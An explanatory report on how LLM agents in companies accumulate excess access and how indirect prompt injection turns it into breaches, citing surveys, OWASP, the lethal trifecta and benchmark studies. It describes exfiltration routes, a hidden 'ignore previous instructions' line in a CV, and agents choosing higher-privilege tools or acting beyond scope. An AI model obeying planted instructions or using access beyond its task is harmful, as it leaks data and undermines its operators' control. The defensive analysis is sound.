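# Language models with too much access: the risk of a major breach and the cost of delaying security

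## Language models with access to company systems

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should come next. By itself, it can only write. Companies now connect these models to mail, files, databases and the systems that run their products so that the models can look things up and carry out tasks. This makes the models far more useful, but it also means that a mistake in a model's output, or a malicious sentence in something it reads, can lead to a customer list being emailed to an outsider.

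A mid-sized company might give its office staff an assistant that can read the company's mail, search its shared files and send messages. An employee could ask it to find the latest quote from a packaging supplier and send it to finance, who would have it within a minute. The access used for this routine task is also enough for a serious leak, because the assistant can both read confidential information and send it to others.

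### How an agent acts

The assistant is an *agent*, a language model that can act through software tools, for example by reading mail, querying a database or running code. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from five countries, adds that agents pursue loosely specified goals, make multi-step plans and work without a person supervising each step.

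"Act" needs some care, because the model never touches the mail server. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle:

1. The company's application sends the model the employee's request, along with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of a tool, say a mail search, and the details, say the supplier's name.
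3. Ordinary software reads that request, runs the search and sends the result back as text.
4. The model either asks for another tool or writes its final answer.

For the supplier's quote, the cycle might run once to search the mail, once to find the attachment in the shared files and once to send the message. Anthropic says that "the model never runs anything on its own." The customer's software runs most tools, and Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search.

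A company can set a firm limit in the ordinary software between the model and the company's systems. If the list of tools includes none that can delete mail, not even a general-purpose one, the model cannot delete any. The weak point is the text the tools return. Search results, which a stranger may have written, reach the model in the same stream as the employee's instructions.

### Whose privileges the request runs under

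A *privilege* is permission to read, change or delete something in a computer system. A mail server checks the account or key sent with a request, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the request. The key is usually an *access token*, which lets one program act in another on a user's behalf. Many systems issue these tokens through a standard called OAuth. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data, also relies on OAuth (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST).

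The company has to decide which credentials the assistant uses. If it uses the token of the employee who is asking, it can open whatever that employee can open. If it uses one powerful account for everybody, an intern's question runs with access to the directors' files, and only the assistant's own programming keeps the intern from reaching them.

*Least privilege* is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. Any access an agent has beyond that is *excess access*. Even the more careful of the two set-ups leaves plenty of it, because the employee may be allowed to open thousands of files, while forwarding a quote requires only one.

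In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) propose a way to score an agent's tools. Reading and searching score 0. Changes the user can undo, such as saving a draft or moving a file, score 1. Actions that can't be undone or that outsiders can see, such as sending, deleting, sharing and paying, score 4. Iyer and Babu call the total for all the tools an agent has at a given moment its weighted attack surface. If the office assistant can read mail, search files, save drafts, send mail, delete mail and share files, its score is 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. Summarising a message needs only the reading tool, so all 13 points are excess for that task. Forwarding the quote also needs the sending tool, which leaves 9 excess points.

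The weights are a judgement, and Iyer and Babu say the exact value of 4 is not very important. A more serious gap, for anyone worried about leaks, is that reading counts as harmless. An assistant that can read every payroll file scores no higher than one that can read a single folder, yet the first could leak far more if it can also send mail. Iyer and Babu concede that a tool that is safe on its own may be dangerous when combined with others, and that their levels don't account for this.

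Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to older software. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so someone can list the access it needs, but nobody can write a complete list for an assistant that takes requests in plain language. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent when "its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". In November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as soliciting comments.

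### Confused deputies and planted instructions

Excess access can turn an agent into what security engineers have long called a *confused deputy*, a program that ends up using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The six agencies give a simple example. A company lets an agent install software updates and, for convenience, gives it permission to write anywhere in the file system. An insider who isn't allowed to delete the firewall logs asks the agent to apply the latest patch and also clean up those logs. The agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it.

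In another of their scenarios, an agent handles purchasing and has broad access to finance systems, mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to rewrite contracts and approve payments. Every action carries the agent's trusted identity, so the records look normal and the company discovers the attack late.

An attacker may be able to misuse a language model without taking over anything. *Prompt injection* means placing text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. He explains that a model has no separate channels for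 instructions and data, and only predicts what comes next in a single run of text. He calls such models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will remove the weakness completely.

In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker has no direct contact with the system, and the planted text arrives in an email, a web page or a document. This kind threatens the office assistant because anyone can send the company an email. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, but the two put different things at risk. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. David C concludes that a designer should assume a successful injection is as bad as giving the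 attacker the tools directly. For the office assistant, that means assuming the attacker has access to the company's mail and files.

A *breach* is an event in which data or systems are exposed to, or altered by, someone not entitled to access or change them. That person can be a colleague. If the assistant shows an intern the directors' salaries, that is a breach even if no data leaves the company. A rude or false answer is not a breach. An agent deleting records on its own initiative fits the definition less neatly, since the software had permission, but it counts as a breach because no entitled person ordered the deletion.

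### Excessive agency

The best-known name for the whole problem is "excessive agency", a term from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software weaknesses. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the model to go wrong. It traces the weakness to three causes.

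Excessive functionality means that an agent has more tools than its task requires, or tools that can do more than the task requires. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might choose a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them.

A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses has rights the task does not require. OWASP's example is an extension that only needs to read from a database but logs in with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records. This differs from excessive functionality because the tool itself may offer only reading, even though its account can delete. Such a tool may be safe in normal use, but anyone who finds a way around it can use the extra rights. If a tool accepts free-form database commands, the model can use those rights directly.

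Excessive autonomy means that the system takes high-impact actions without anyone checking them, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. Strictly speaking, this is a missing check rather than an access right. The check would give a person the chance to stop a bad request before the software carries it out.

OWASP describes a case very close to the office assistant. A personal assistant has access to a mailbox to summarise incoming mail, but the extension its developer chose can also send messages. A malicious email gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers one remedy for each cause: an extension that can only read, an OAuth token that covers only reading, or a rule that the user must review every message and press "send". The two read-only remedies prevent the forwarding however cleverly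 the attacker words the email, while the review works only as long as the user reads the drafts.

Sending messages is half of the office assistant's job, though, so read-only access would stop the attack but also keep the assistant from doing that work. The company can still restrict its access, for instance by limiting who can receive the messages or which folders the assistant can search, but some of the danger comes from access the task requires. Any estimate of what least privilege would save has to exclude that part of the danger.

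Excessive agency ranked third in the newest OWASP (2026) list of LLM risks, which tested expert opinion against thousands of recorded incidents. It was sixth a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to companies' strong efforts to fight injection, which mean fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or victims seldom worked out what had happened. The ranking reflects what experienced people worry about and does not measure how often breaches occur.

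### Three risks that share the headlines

Published figures on "AI breaches" often combine largely unrelated things. One is the risk discussed here, that an organisation's own model misuses or leaks something through the access the organisation gave it.

Another risk is attackers who use AI. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that criminals and other hostile groups use models to scout targets and develop attack software faster. These attackers can harm a company that hasn't connected a model to anything, and reducing an assistant's privileges will not keep them out.

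The remaining one is flawed code. A model writes a program with a security hole, a developer ships it, and someone finds the hole months later. The remedy is better code review and testing, and the model may have had no access to company systems.

Most cases can be classified by asking whether the loss would have happened if the organisation's own model had had no access. If an attacker uses AI to write an email that fools the AI office assistant, the case still counts because the loss depended on the assistant's access. The same is true if a coding agent deletes a live database. If an employee pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot, the contract has leaked whether or not the company ever built an agent, so the case does not count, although surveys often include it.

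### The claim and the meaning of "major"

The claim under test is that organisations give agents *excess access*, which a *trigger* eventually turns to harmful use, causing a *loss*. Under the same claim, each year of *delay* in fixing the access raises the expected cost because the organisation is exposed for longer.

Any step in this argument could be wrong. Models might have less unnecessary access than it seems, or have it only where it can do little harm. Triggers might be rare, or models might get good enough at ignoring planted instructions that few succeed. However, OWASP also lists ambiguous requests and model error as triggers, which require no attack, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an assistant that took another customer off a gym's waiting list to get its user into a class. Losses might be frequent but trivial, like that one. Delaying security might even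 be sensible if security tools are quickly getting cheaper and little goes wrong in the meantime.

Whether the losses are trivial depends on what counts as a "major" breach. One official definition comes from OMB, the White House budget office, which told US federal agencies in 2016 to treat a breach as a "major incident", and to notify Congress, if it involves unauthorised access to the personal data of 100,000 or more people. The definition also covers unauthorised copying, changing or deleting of the data, all of which AI agents can do. The rule applies only to government bodies, but its threshold is clear, and many breach reports give the number of people affected.

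The number of people affected does not measure the harm from a fraudulent payment or a wiped production system. For those breaches, a direct loss of $10 million can serve as the threshold. This figure is a convention with no official source, and it equals $100 per person at the 100,000-person threshold. A breach is major if it passes either threshold.

Both thresholds are crude. A leak of 500 psychiatric records would not qualify as a major breach, though it can do more harm than a leak of 100,000 email addresses. Small companies can also cross the threshold. The office assistant's employer may have only 200 staff, but a single attachment is enough to cross it if someone once saved an export of the customer database to the shared files.

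## How models come to hold more access than they need

The office assistant can read an old export of the customer database, although nobody at the company decided that it should. Access like this builds up through smaller decisions, each of which seems reasonable to the person making it. For example, an administrator might switch on an assistant to improve search, or a developer might reuse a working key to meet a deadline, without considering how much access this gives the model.

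### Inheriting an employee's account

When an administrator turns on an assistant for the whole staff, it often runs with the permissions of whoever is using it. The assistant can open only what that employee could already open, so the administrator grants no new access and sees nothing change. But most employees don't know how much they can open. A salary spreadsheet that someone once shared with the entire company may have stayed private only because nobody knew where to look, and the assistant can find it when an employee asks an innocent question about pay.

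Leftover permissions are common. Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that 41% of the organisations leave SharePoint sites open to all staff and 33% have files shared with "Everyone". Only 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying an AI tool on this data. At 9%, an agent had taken on the full permissions of the person who deployed it, who may well be an administrator.

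An agent that inherits a worker's permissions is likely to get far more than the worker uses. For the *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), Oso and its partner Cyera, which both sell security software, analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers and found that the workers used 4% of them in 90 days. Much of the other 96% belongs to people who never opened the application. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), only 4 in 100 workers did anything in most applications, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. The 17% figure is the better guide for an agent that works for an active employee, since it would inherit about six times as many permissions as the employee uses.

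Even that is only a rough measure of excess. An accountant may need some permissions only at year-end, which a 90-day window can miss. On the other hand, Oso counts the permission to read documents as used if a worker opens one document out of a thousand. Workers touched 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. All these figures describe people's accounts, and nobody has yet published a comparable measurement for agents' accounts.

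The logs don't help much either, because when an agent uses an employee's account, they record its actions under the employee's name. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, reported that more than two-thirds of organisations in a survey could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

### Tokens that employees approve

An employee who wants an AI tool to sort her mail can often connect it herself. The tool shows her a consent screen listing its *scopes*, the permissions its access token will carry in each service, and she clicks to approve them. The tool's maker chooses the scopes, and may request access to mail and files for a tool that needs only her calendar. If she refuses, she may not be able to use the tool at all.

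The security team may never hear about it, since there is often nothing to install or buy. The token may also keep working long after she has forgotten the tool. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 68% of the workers surveyed used AI agents, so there are many opportunities for this to happen. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, a security vendor, 26% had seen an AI agent or tool connect to systems without security approval in the past year (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). That figure covers every kind of connection, including ones developers set up.

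### Reused service accounts

A developer who connects an agent to a database needs credentials. The company often has a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Someone created it for an older job and gave it broad rights. The developer can use its key immediately, while setting up a narrower account requires working out which tables the agent needs, asking for approval and testing the result. Ev Kontsevoy, who runs the access-control company Teleport, writes in SC Media's *The real crisis* that for teams trying to ship fast, "broad privileges are easier than task-limited ones."

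The older program may have had those rights for years without trouble, because its code never used most of them. An agent writes its own requests, so it can use any of the account's rights that its tools allow.

Decisions to give agents access tend to escape review. AIwire (2025) reported that people usually need a manager's approval for access, while agents often get it directly from the IT department, faster and with fewer checks. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, describes companies relying on shared credentials with broad permissions. Fewer than half of the executives could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorised to do.

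According to Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), agents have write access to email at 40% of organisations, to code repositories at 25% and to identity providers at 8%. An identity provider controls who can log in to what, so an agent that can change it may be able to give itself or someone else more access. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that at 18% of organisations, Amazon's AI services could immediately take on roles with seriously excessive permissions.

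### Wide defaults in cloud products

A company that runs an agent on a cloud platform may also rely on an account it didn't create. *Double Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines the Agent Engine in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building and running agents. By default, an agent there ran under a "service agent", an account that Google creates and manages. Google chose the account's permissions, and the customer accepted them by deploying the agent.

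The researchers built an agent with a tool that requested this account's credentials from Google's internal metadata service. With the credentials it returned, they could act as the account from outside the agent. The account could read all the data in the storage buckets of the customer's project, regardless of what the agent was for. It also gave the researchers access to restricted Google repositories, from which they downloaded software images that run the service.

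The token's scopes were also wide, covering Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. However, opening anyone's mail would have required a separate permission that Google does not grant by default. Unit 42 calls this requirement an effective boundary but still considers the scopes a weakness.

This was a demonstration in a controlled environment. A real attacker would first have to take over a company's agent or persuade the company to deploy a malicious one. Google responded by changing the deployment process, documenting which accounts the service uses, and advising customers to supply their own service account with narrower rights. That advice solves the problem only for customers who read it. XM Cyber, another security company, found separate ways to hijack Vertex AI's service agents, and Google replied that the services were "working as intended". Few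 customers would think to check these accounts, which XM Cyber fairly calls "invisible".

### Access left over from pilots

Teams often give an agent wide access during a pilot to find out what it is good for, and plan to narrow that access afterwards. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says that companies put off restricting a new agent until they know it better, "but that day rarely comes." By the end of a successful pilot, people depend on the agent, and removing a permission might break something they use. Leaving it in place causes no visible problem, so the pilot's access becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

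Companies have the same trouble with ordinary accounts. The identity-security company Veza found 824,000 accounts, 8% of those it examined, that had no human owner in the personnel records but could still be used to access systems. If companies forget to close the accounts of people who have left, they will probably also forget to close agents' accounts, since there is no resignation to prompt them.

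### When the model picks the stronger tool

When several of an agent's tools could do a job, the model chooses between them. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, it might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open mail and files. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (June 2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues tested how well models make that choice. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and business. Each task comes with six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher, and any one of the six is enough. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the lower-privilege tools were sufficient.

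The agent had up to five turns. To test how it responded to failures, the researchers made the weaker tools return temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a dropped connection. They counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool while it still had a weaker one left to try.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, two small models that anyone can download. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the much larger Qwen3.5-397B had rates between 27% and 40%, depending on the field.

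The temporary errors mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool in 53 of 544 cases, nearly all of them after an error. It did so straight away in only 5 cases, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These rates therefore reflect how agents behave when tools keep failing, and would be lower under normal conditions. An engineer would usually know that a dropped connection is no reason to log in as an administrator, although a busy one would arguably also use a stronger tool after trying two weaker ones.

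General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructing agents to prefer weaker tools worked at first, but less well once the tools began to fail. Training agents on which tool to choose worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27% with little loss of general ability.

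That is still more than one in four cases. The study was a simulation with small sets of interchangeable tools, so the rates in real companies could be quite different. Whatever the rate, a company can prevent any model from choosing the stronger tool by removing that tool from the list.

### Fewer people checking

Excess access is more dangerous when nobody approves what an agent does with it. In the Illumio survey, published in October 2026, 70% of respondents said their AI now makes decisions and takes actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Zorz also reports that 84% claimed to know how their AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), published in November, covers a separate survey in which over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could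 act on its own.

The 70% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the decisions could be small. The security company Darktrace found much more caution when it asked security professionals about AI in their own operations centres. Only 14% let it act independently, while 70% required human approval. Both results can be true, since a company may let an agent sort support tickets on its own and still require a person to approve any change to its defences.

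*The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company JumpCloud, the share of organisations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. Over the same period, the share letting AI take such actions with no person involved rose from 11% to 26%. If these figures are roughly right, companies are dropping human review, which OWASP recommends as a check on excessive autonomy, for the actions where it matters most.

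### Does excess access cause more incidents?

For *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), Teleport hired a market research firm, which telephoned 205 infrastructure security leaders at organisations with 500 or more employees in December 2025. Of these leaders, 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get, and 19% said significantly more. Among organisations with over-privileged AI, 76% reported incidents, compared with 17% of those that Teleport classed as using least privilege.

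The gap is too large to be due to chance. If the least-privilege group was the remaining 30% of the sample, it had about 60 organisations, of which about 10 reported an incident. With a group that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 28%, still far below 76%.

The 76% incident rate must include suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. Overall, 35% of respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one, for a total of 59%. Weighting the two groups by size gives nearly the same figure (0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%). Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure covered agents, compliance automation and communication between machines. Many of the incidents may have been outages or bad configurations in which no data leaked. The published rates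 also cover no stated period, so 76% can't be used as a yearly breach rate.

The "least privilege" label is doubtful too. Teleport asked how an AI system's access compared with a human's, and the sizes of the two groups suggest that it divided the sample by the answers. If so, a company whose agents have the same access as its staff would count as using least privilege, even though Oso found that staff have far more access than they use.

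The biggest problem is that the two groups probably differ in other ways. Incident rates were 84% in financial services and 44% in manufacturing, and 72% among organisations confident in their AI deployment but 33% among the rest. Confident companies probably have more incidents because they use AI more widely, which gives it more access and more chances to fail. Careful companies may also train their staff better and test more before launch. And a company that has just had an incident is more likely to have checked its agents' permissions and found them excessive, in which case the incident led it to report excessive access. Teleport calls privilege the most predictive factor in its survey, but its report compares factors one at a time and does not separate their effects.

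Teleport's figures may be accurate, but the company also sells software for limiting access, which is a reason to want better evidence before concluding that least privilege prevents three-quarters of incidents.

A randomised trial could test whether limiting agents' access reduces incidents. A large company, or a group of them, could randomly choose which teams' agents get access limited to their tasks and which keep the usual access, with the same models and similar work in both groups. Investigators who don't know which group an agent belongs to would then count incidents from the logs, using a definition fixed in advance. Companies that eventually want to restrict every agent could randomise the order in which they do it and compare the teams already restricted with those still waiting.

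If the true effect were as large as 76% versus 17%, a few dozen independent teams would be enough to show it. Serious breaches are much harder to study because they are rarer. If least privilege halved the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, a trial would need roughly 2,300 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. A more practical trial would count attempts to open files outside the task, or plant harmless test instructions and record how often agents obey them. This would measure the danger, but not how often it leads to a loss.

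### Why companies skip the review

In the Illumio survey, 69% of respondents thought restricting an AI system's access was more important than foreseeing every threat. Yet Lagonsin reported that only 25% named defining permitted actions as one of their two main controls, and Zorz reported that 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

One reason models hold more access than they need is that companies decide on access while executives push for faster adoption, as CoreView's *2026 State of AI in Microsoft 365* (2026) describes. A manager judged on how many staff use the assistant gains nothing from a review that delays its launch by a month. Security teams are under pressure too. CXO Insight Middle East's *Delinea report finds 90% of organisations pressure security teams* (2026) reports that 90% of organisations surveyed by Delinea, an identity-security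 vendor, pressed those teams to loosen identity controls for AI.

It is often unclear who is responsible for an agent. Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved it should answer for what it does, while the security chief sets its limits. When nobody is named, he says, the security team becomes responsible by default. That team then has to review the agent's access without knowing the work well enough to tell which permissions are unnecessary, and the people who know the work have no reason to raise the question.

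Many companies also think they have dealt with the problem. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders in which 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of enterprises in the same survey had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. These must include some of the enterprises whose leaders were confident.

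But some of the difficulty of limiting access would remain even in a company with plenty of time and clear responsibilities, because future requests are hard to predict. A reviewer can easily list what the office assistant needs to forward a supplier's quote. The next request might be about a contract dispute from three years ago, involving people who have since left and folders the reviewer has never heard of. Booth and colleagues put this problem to the public. The obvious solution is to start with wide access, watch what the agent uses and remove the rest, but companies tend not to finish the process.

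### The case for broad access

Companies often grant broad access on purpose. Oso, which has a commercial interest in tighter permissions, says they do it to avoid blocking people's work. An employee who lacks a permission has to stop and ask for it, and each delay costs money, while an unused permission usually costs nothing. Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, writes in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that companies used to tolerate excess access because, although it was sloppy, cleaning it up wasn't worth the expense. People work slowly, use some judgement and don't want to be fired, so most of the excess did no harm.

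Agents weaken that bargain because they act much faster and a planted instruction can mislead them. But blocking work is still as much of a problem as before. An agent that has to stop for permission at every third step saves nobody any time, and Oso concedes that companies sometimes restrict agents "so tightly they become useless". Such restrictions can sacrifice considerable benefits. In the Teleport survey, 66% of respondents said AI had improved the time it takes to investigate incidents, and no one can say beforehand which records will matter in an investigation.

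According to CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot*, 66% of enterprises have delayed or cancelled deployments of the assistant because it might expose confidential data. So many companies take the risk seriously, at least when the product is well known, but they also go without the assistant's help.

The argument for broad access is much stronger for some permissions than for others. An agent looking for the cause of an outage may need to read thousands of log files that nobody could have listed in advance, but it doesn't need permission to delete them or send them outside the company. Reading can still expose secrets, so even read access should exclude payroll and customer records.

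## How hidden instructions turn access into a leak

Excess access does no harm until something makes the agent use it. The office assistant could have access to that old customer export for years without any outsider seeing it. Security researchers study prompt injection more than any other trigger, partly because an attacker may only need to send an email.

### The path of one email

A stranger emails the company's purchasing address. Most of the message is an ordinary sales enquiry, but a few sentences tell the assistant to send certain information to a given destination. The mail server delivers the message normally, since it doesn't exploit any flaw in the server. The instructions have no effect until an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.

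The assistant calls its mail-reading tool, and ordinary software returns the text of the new messages, including the stranger's. The model then has to continue a text that contains requests from both the employee and the stranger. A good model will usually just summarise the stranger's message. If it treats the stranger's requests as instructions, it calls another tool to search the shared files.

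The file server checks the access token, which carries the employee's permissions. Those permissions cover the customer export, so the server returns the file. The model then uses the sending tool to mail the file to the stranger. Both actions comply with the servers' rules, and the employee gets her summary.

An agent that can open web addresses can send data out without a mail tool. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates a similar attack on Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's project-tracking and document software. A user uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site and opened it, which left the data in the site's logs. Rovo didn't ask for approval, and the chat showed no trace of the theft afterwards. Turning off web search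 for the whole organisation didn't stop the attack, because Rovo could still open web addresses.

### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that such thefts are possible when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. An attacker needs all three, so removing any one of them prevents the theft.

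If the office assistant can't open anything private, the stranger can still mislead it, but it has nothing worth stealing. If it never reads text from outside the company, the stranger can't get instructions to it. And if it can't send anything out, the assistant might still put the customer export in the summary, but the stranger will never see it.

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of leak, including ChatGPT, Slack and several versions of Microsoft's Copilot. He says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave. That makes sense, since an assistant that can't read private data or incoming documents is of little use in an office. But these routes are easy to overlook. Data can leave in the address of an image that a tool loads from the web, or in a link that the user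 clicks.

The problem is worse when customers combine tools themselves. Each vendor can secure its own product, but nobody checks what happens when a company connects one vendor's file search to another's web browser. A single mail tool can supply all three parts, because an inbox contains private messages and text from strangers, and the tool can send replies.

The trifecta covers data theft but not every kind of breach. An agent that can delete records or make payments can do serious damage even if the company stops it from sending data out.

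### No boundary between instructions and data

Training a model to ignore instructions in emails can reduce the problem, but as David C argues, it can't give the model separate channels for instructions and data. A database can keep the two strictly apart, which is how developers eventually dealt with a similar attack called SQL injection. Developers can train models to give some text priority, mark outside text as data or scan it for attacks, but these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself doesn't enforce.

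Later research supports him. Developers usually label each part of a model's input as coming from the system, the user or the model's own earlier reasoning. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a running log on his blog, describes a 2026 study by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who found that the style of a passage influences models more than its label does. A model may therefore treat a stranger's text as its own reasoning if the text is written in that style.

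This argument doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. A model with no firm boundary could still resist 9,999 attacks out of 10,000. But without that boundary, a company can't rule out a successful attack, so it has to plan for one that gives the attacker control of the agent's tools, as David C advises.

### Why access sets the size of the loss

If the assistant is exposed to *n* independent attacks, each with a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of 0.4% and 1,000 attacks, that chance is about 98%.

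Suppose the assistant can reach an export with 150,000 customers' details, though it needs only a folder with 300 supplier contacts for its work. The company could install a filter that makes each attack ten times less likely to succeed, or it could restrict the assistant to the folder.

| Set-up | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attacks | People exposed if one succeeds | Expected number exposed |
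|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 150,000 | about 147,000 |
| Filter that stops nine in ten successful attacks | 33% | 150,000 | about 49,000 |
| Access to the folder only | 98% | 300 | about 295 |

The filter cuts the expected number by only two-thirds because there are so many attacks that some succeed even at a low success rate. It also does not reduce the worst case, which remains above the 100,000-person threshold for a major breach. Restricting access cuts the loss 500-fold, even though attacks succeed just as often.

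The numbers are invented, and restricting access comes out ahead because the assistant needs almost none of the access it has. If its job were to answer questions about those 150,000 customers, it would need the data, and the filter would be the better choice. With only ten attacks a year, the filter would also cut the risk almost tenfold. So restricting access helps most when an agent has a lot of access it doesn't need and faces many attacks.

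### How often attacks succeed

The published success rates run from zero to over 90%. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report rates near the top of that range in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, a study from March. They connected four models to 122 real tools for managing cloud systems, databases, mail and files in an isolated test environment. They had a language model write 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, and disguised each malicious one with a plausible reason. They paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, which made 500 cases per model in each of two modes.

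The attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases on average when agents decided on each step as they went, and in 79.05% when they wrote a full plan before starting. DeepSeek-v3 was an exception and did slightly worse with a plan. A plan makes a planted request easier to notice because the request isn't part of it, but an agent that sticks to its plan handles surprises badly. Zhang and colleagues tested the models without added defences.

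Attacks succeeded much less often in a large public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

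Both studies tested GPT-5. In the competition, it was among the models that carried out the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts, even when concealment wasn't required. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, it did so in 90.2% of cases when working step by step. The gap may arise partly because the competition counted every attempt, including rough first ideas, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. The way each test presented the planted text probably matters a great deal.

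In the competition, successes also rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of attackers running out of ideas. Attacks that beat the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, were the most reusable. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on it succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. However, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a stranger writing to a company usually wouldn't have.

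*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a challenge closer to the office assistant's situation. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 a mailbox, a file of secrets and about 15 lines of security instructions, and invited the public to get the secrets out by email. According to Willison (2026), about 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed.

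That is good evidence that the agent can resist casual attackers. But after a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping emails it judged to be probable injections, and it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. A company's assistant would receive one malicious email among thousands of normal ones. Most of the attacks were single messages, and Irarrázaval thinks an attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous.

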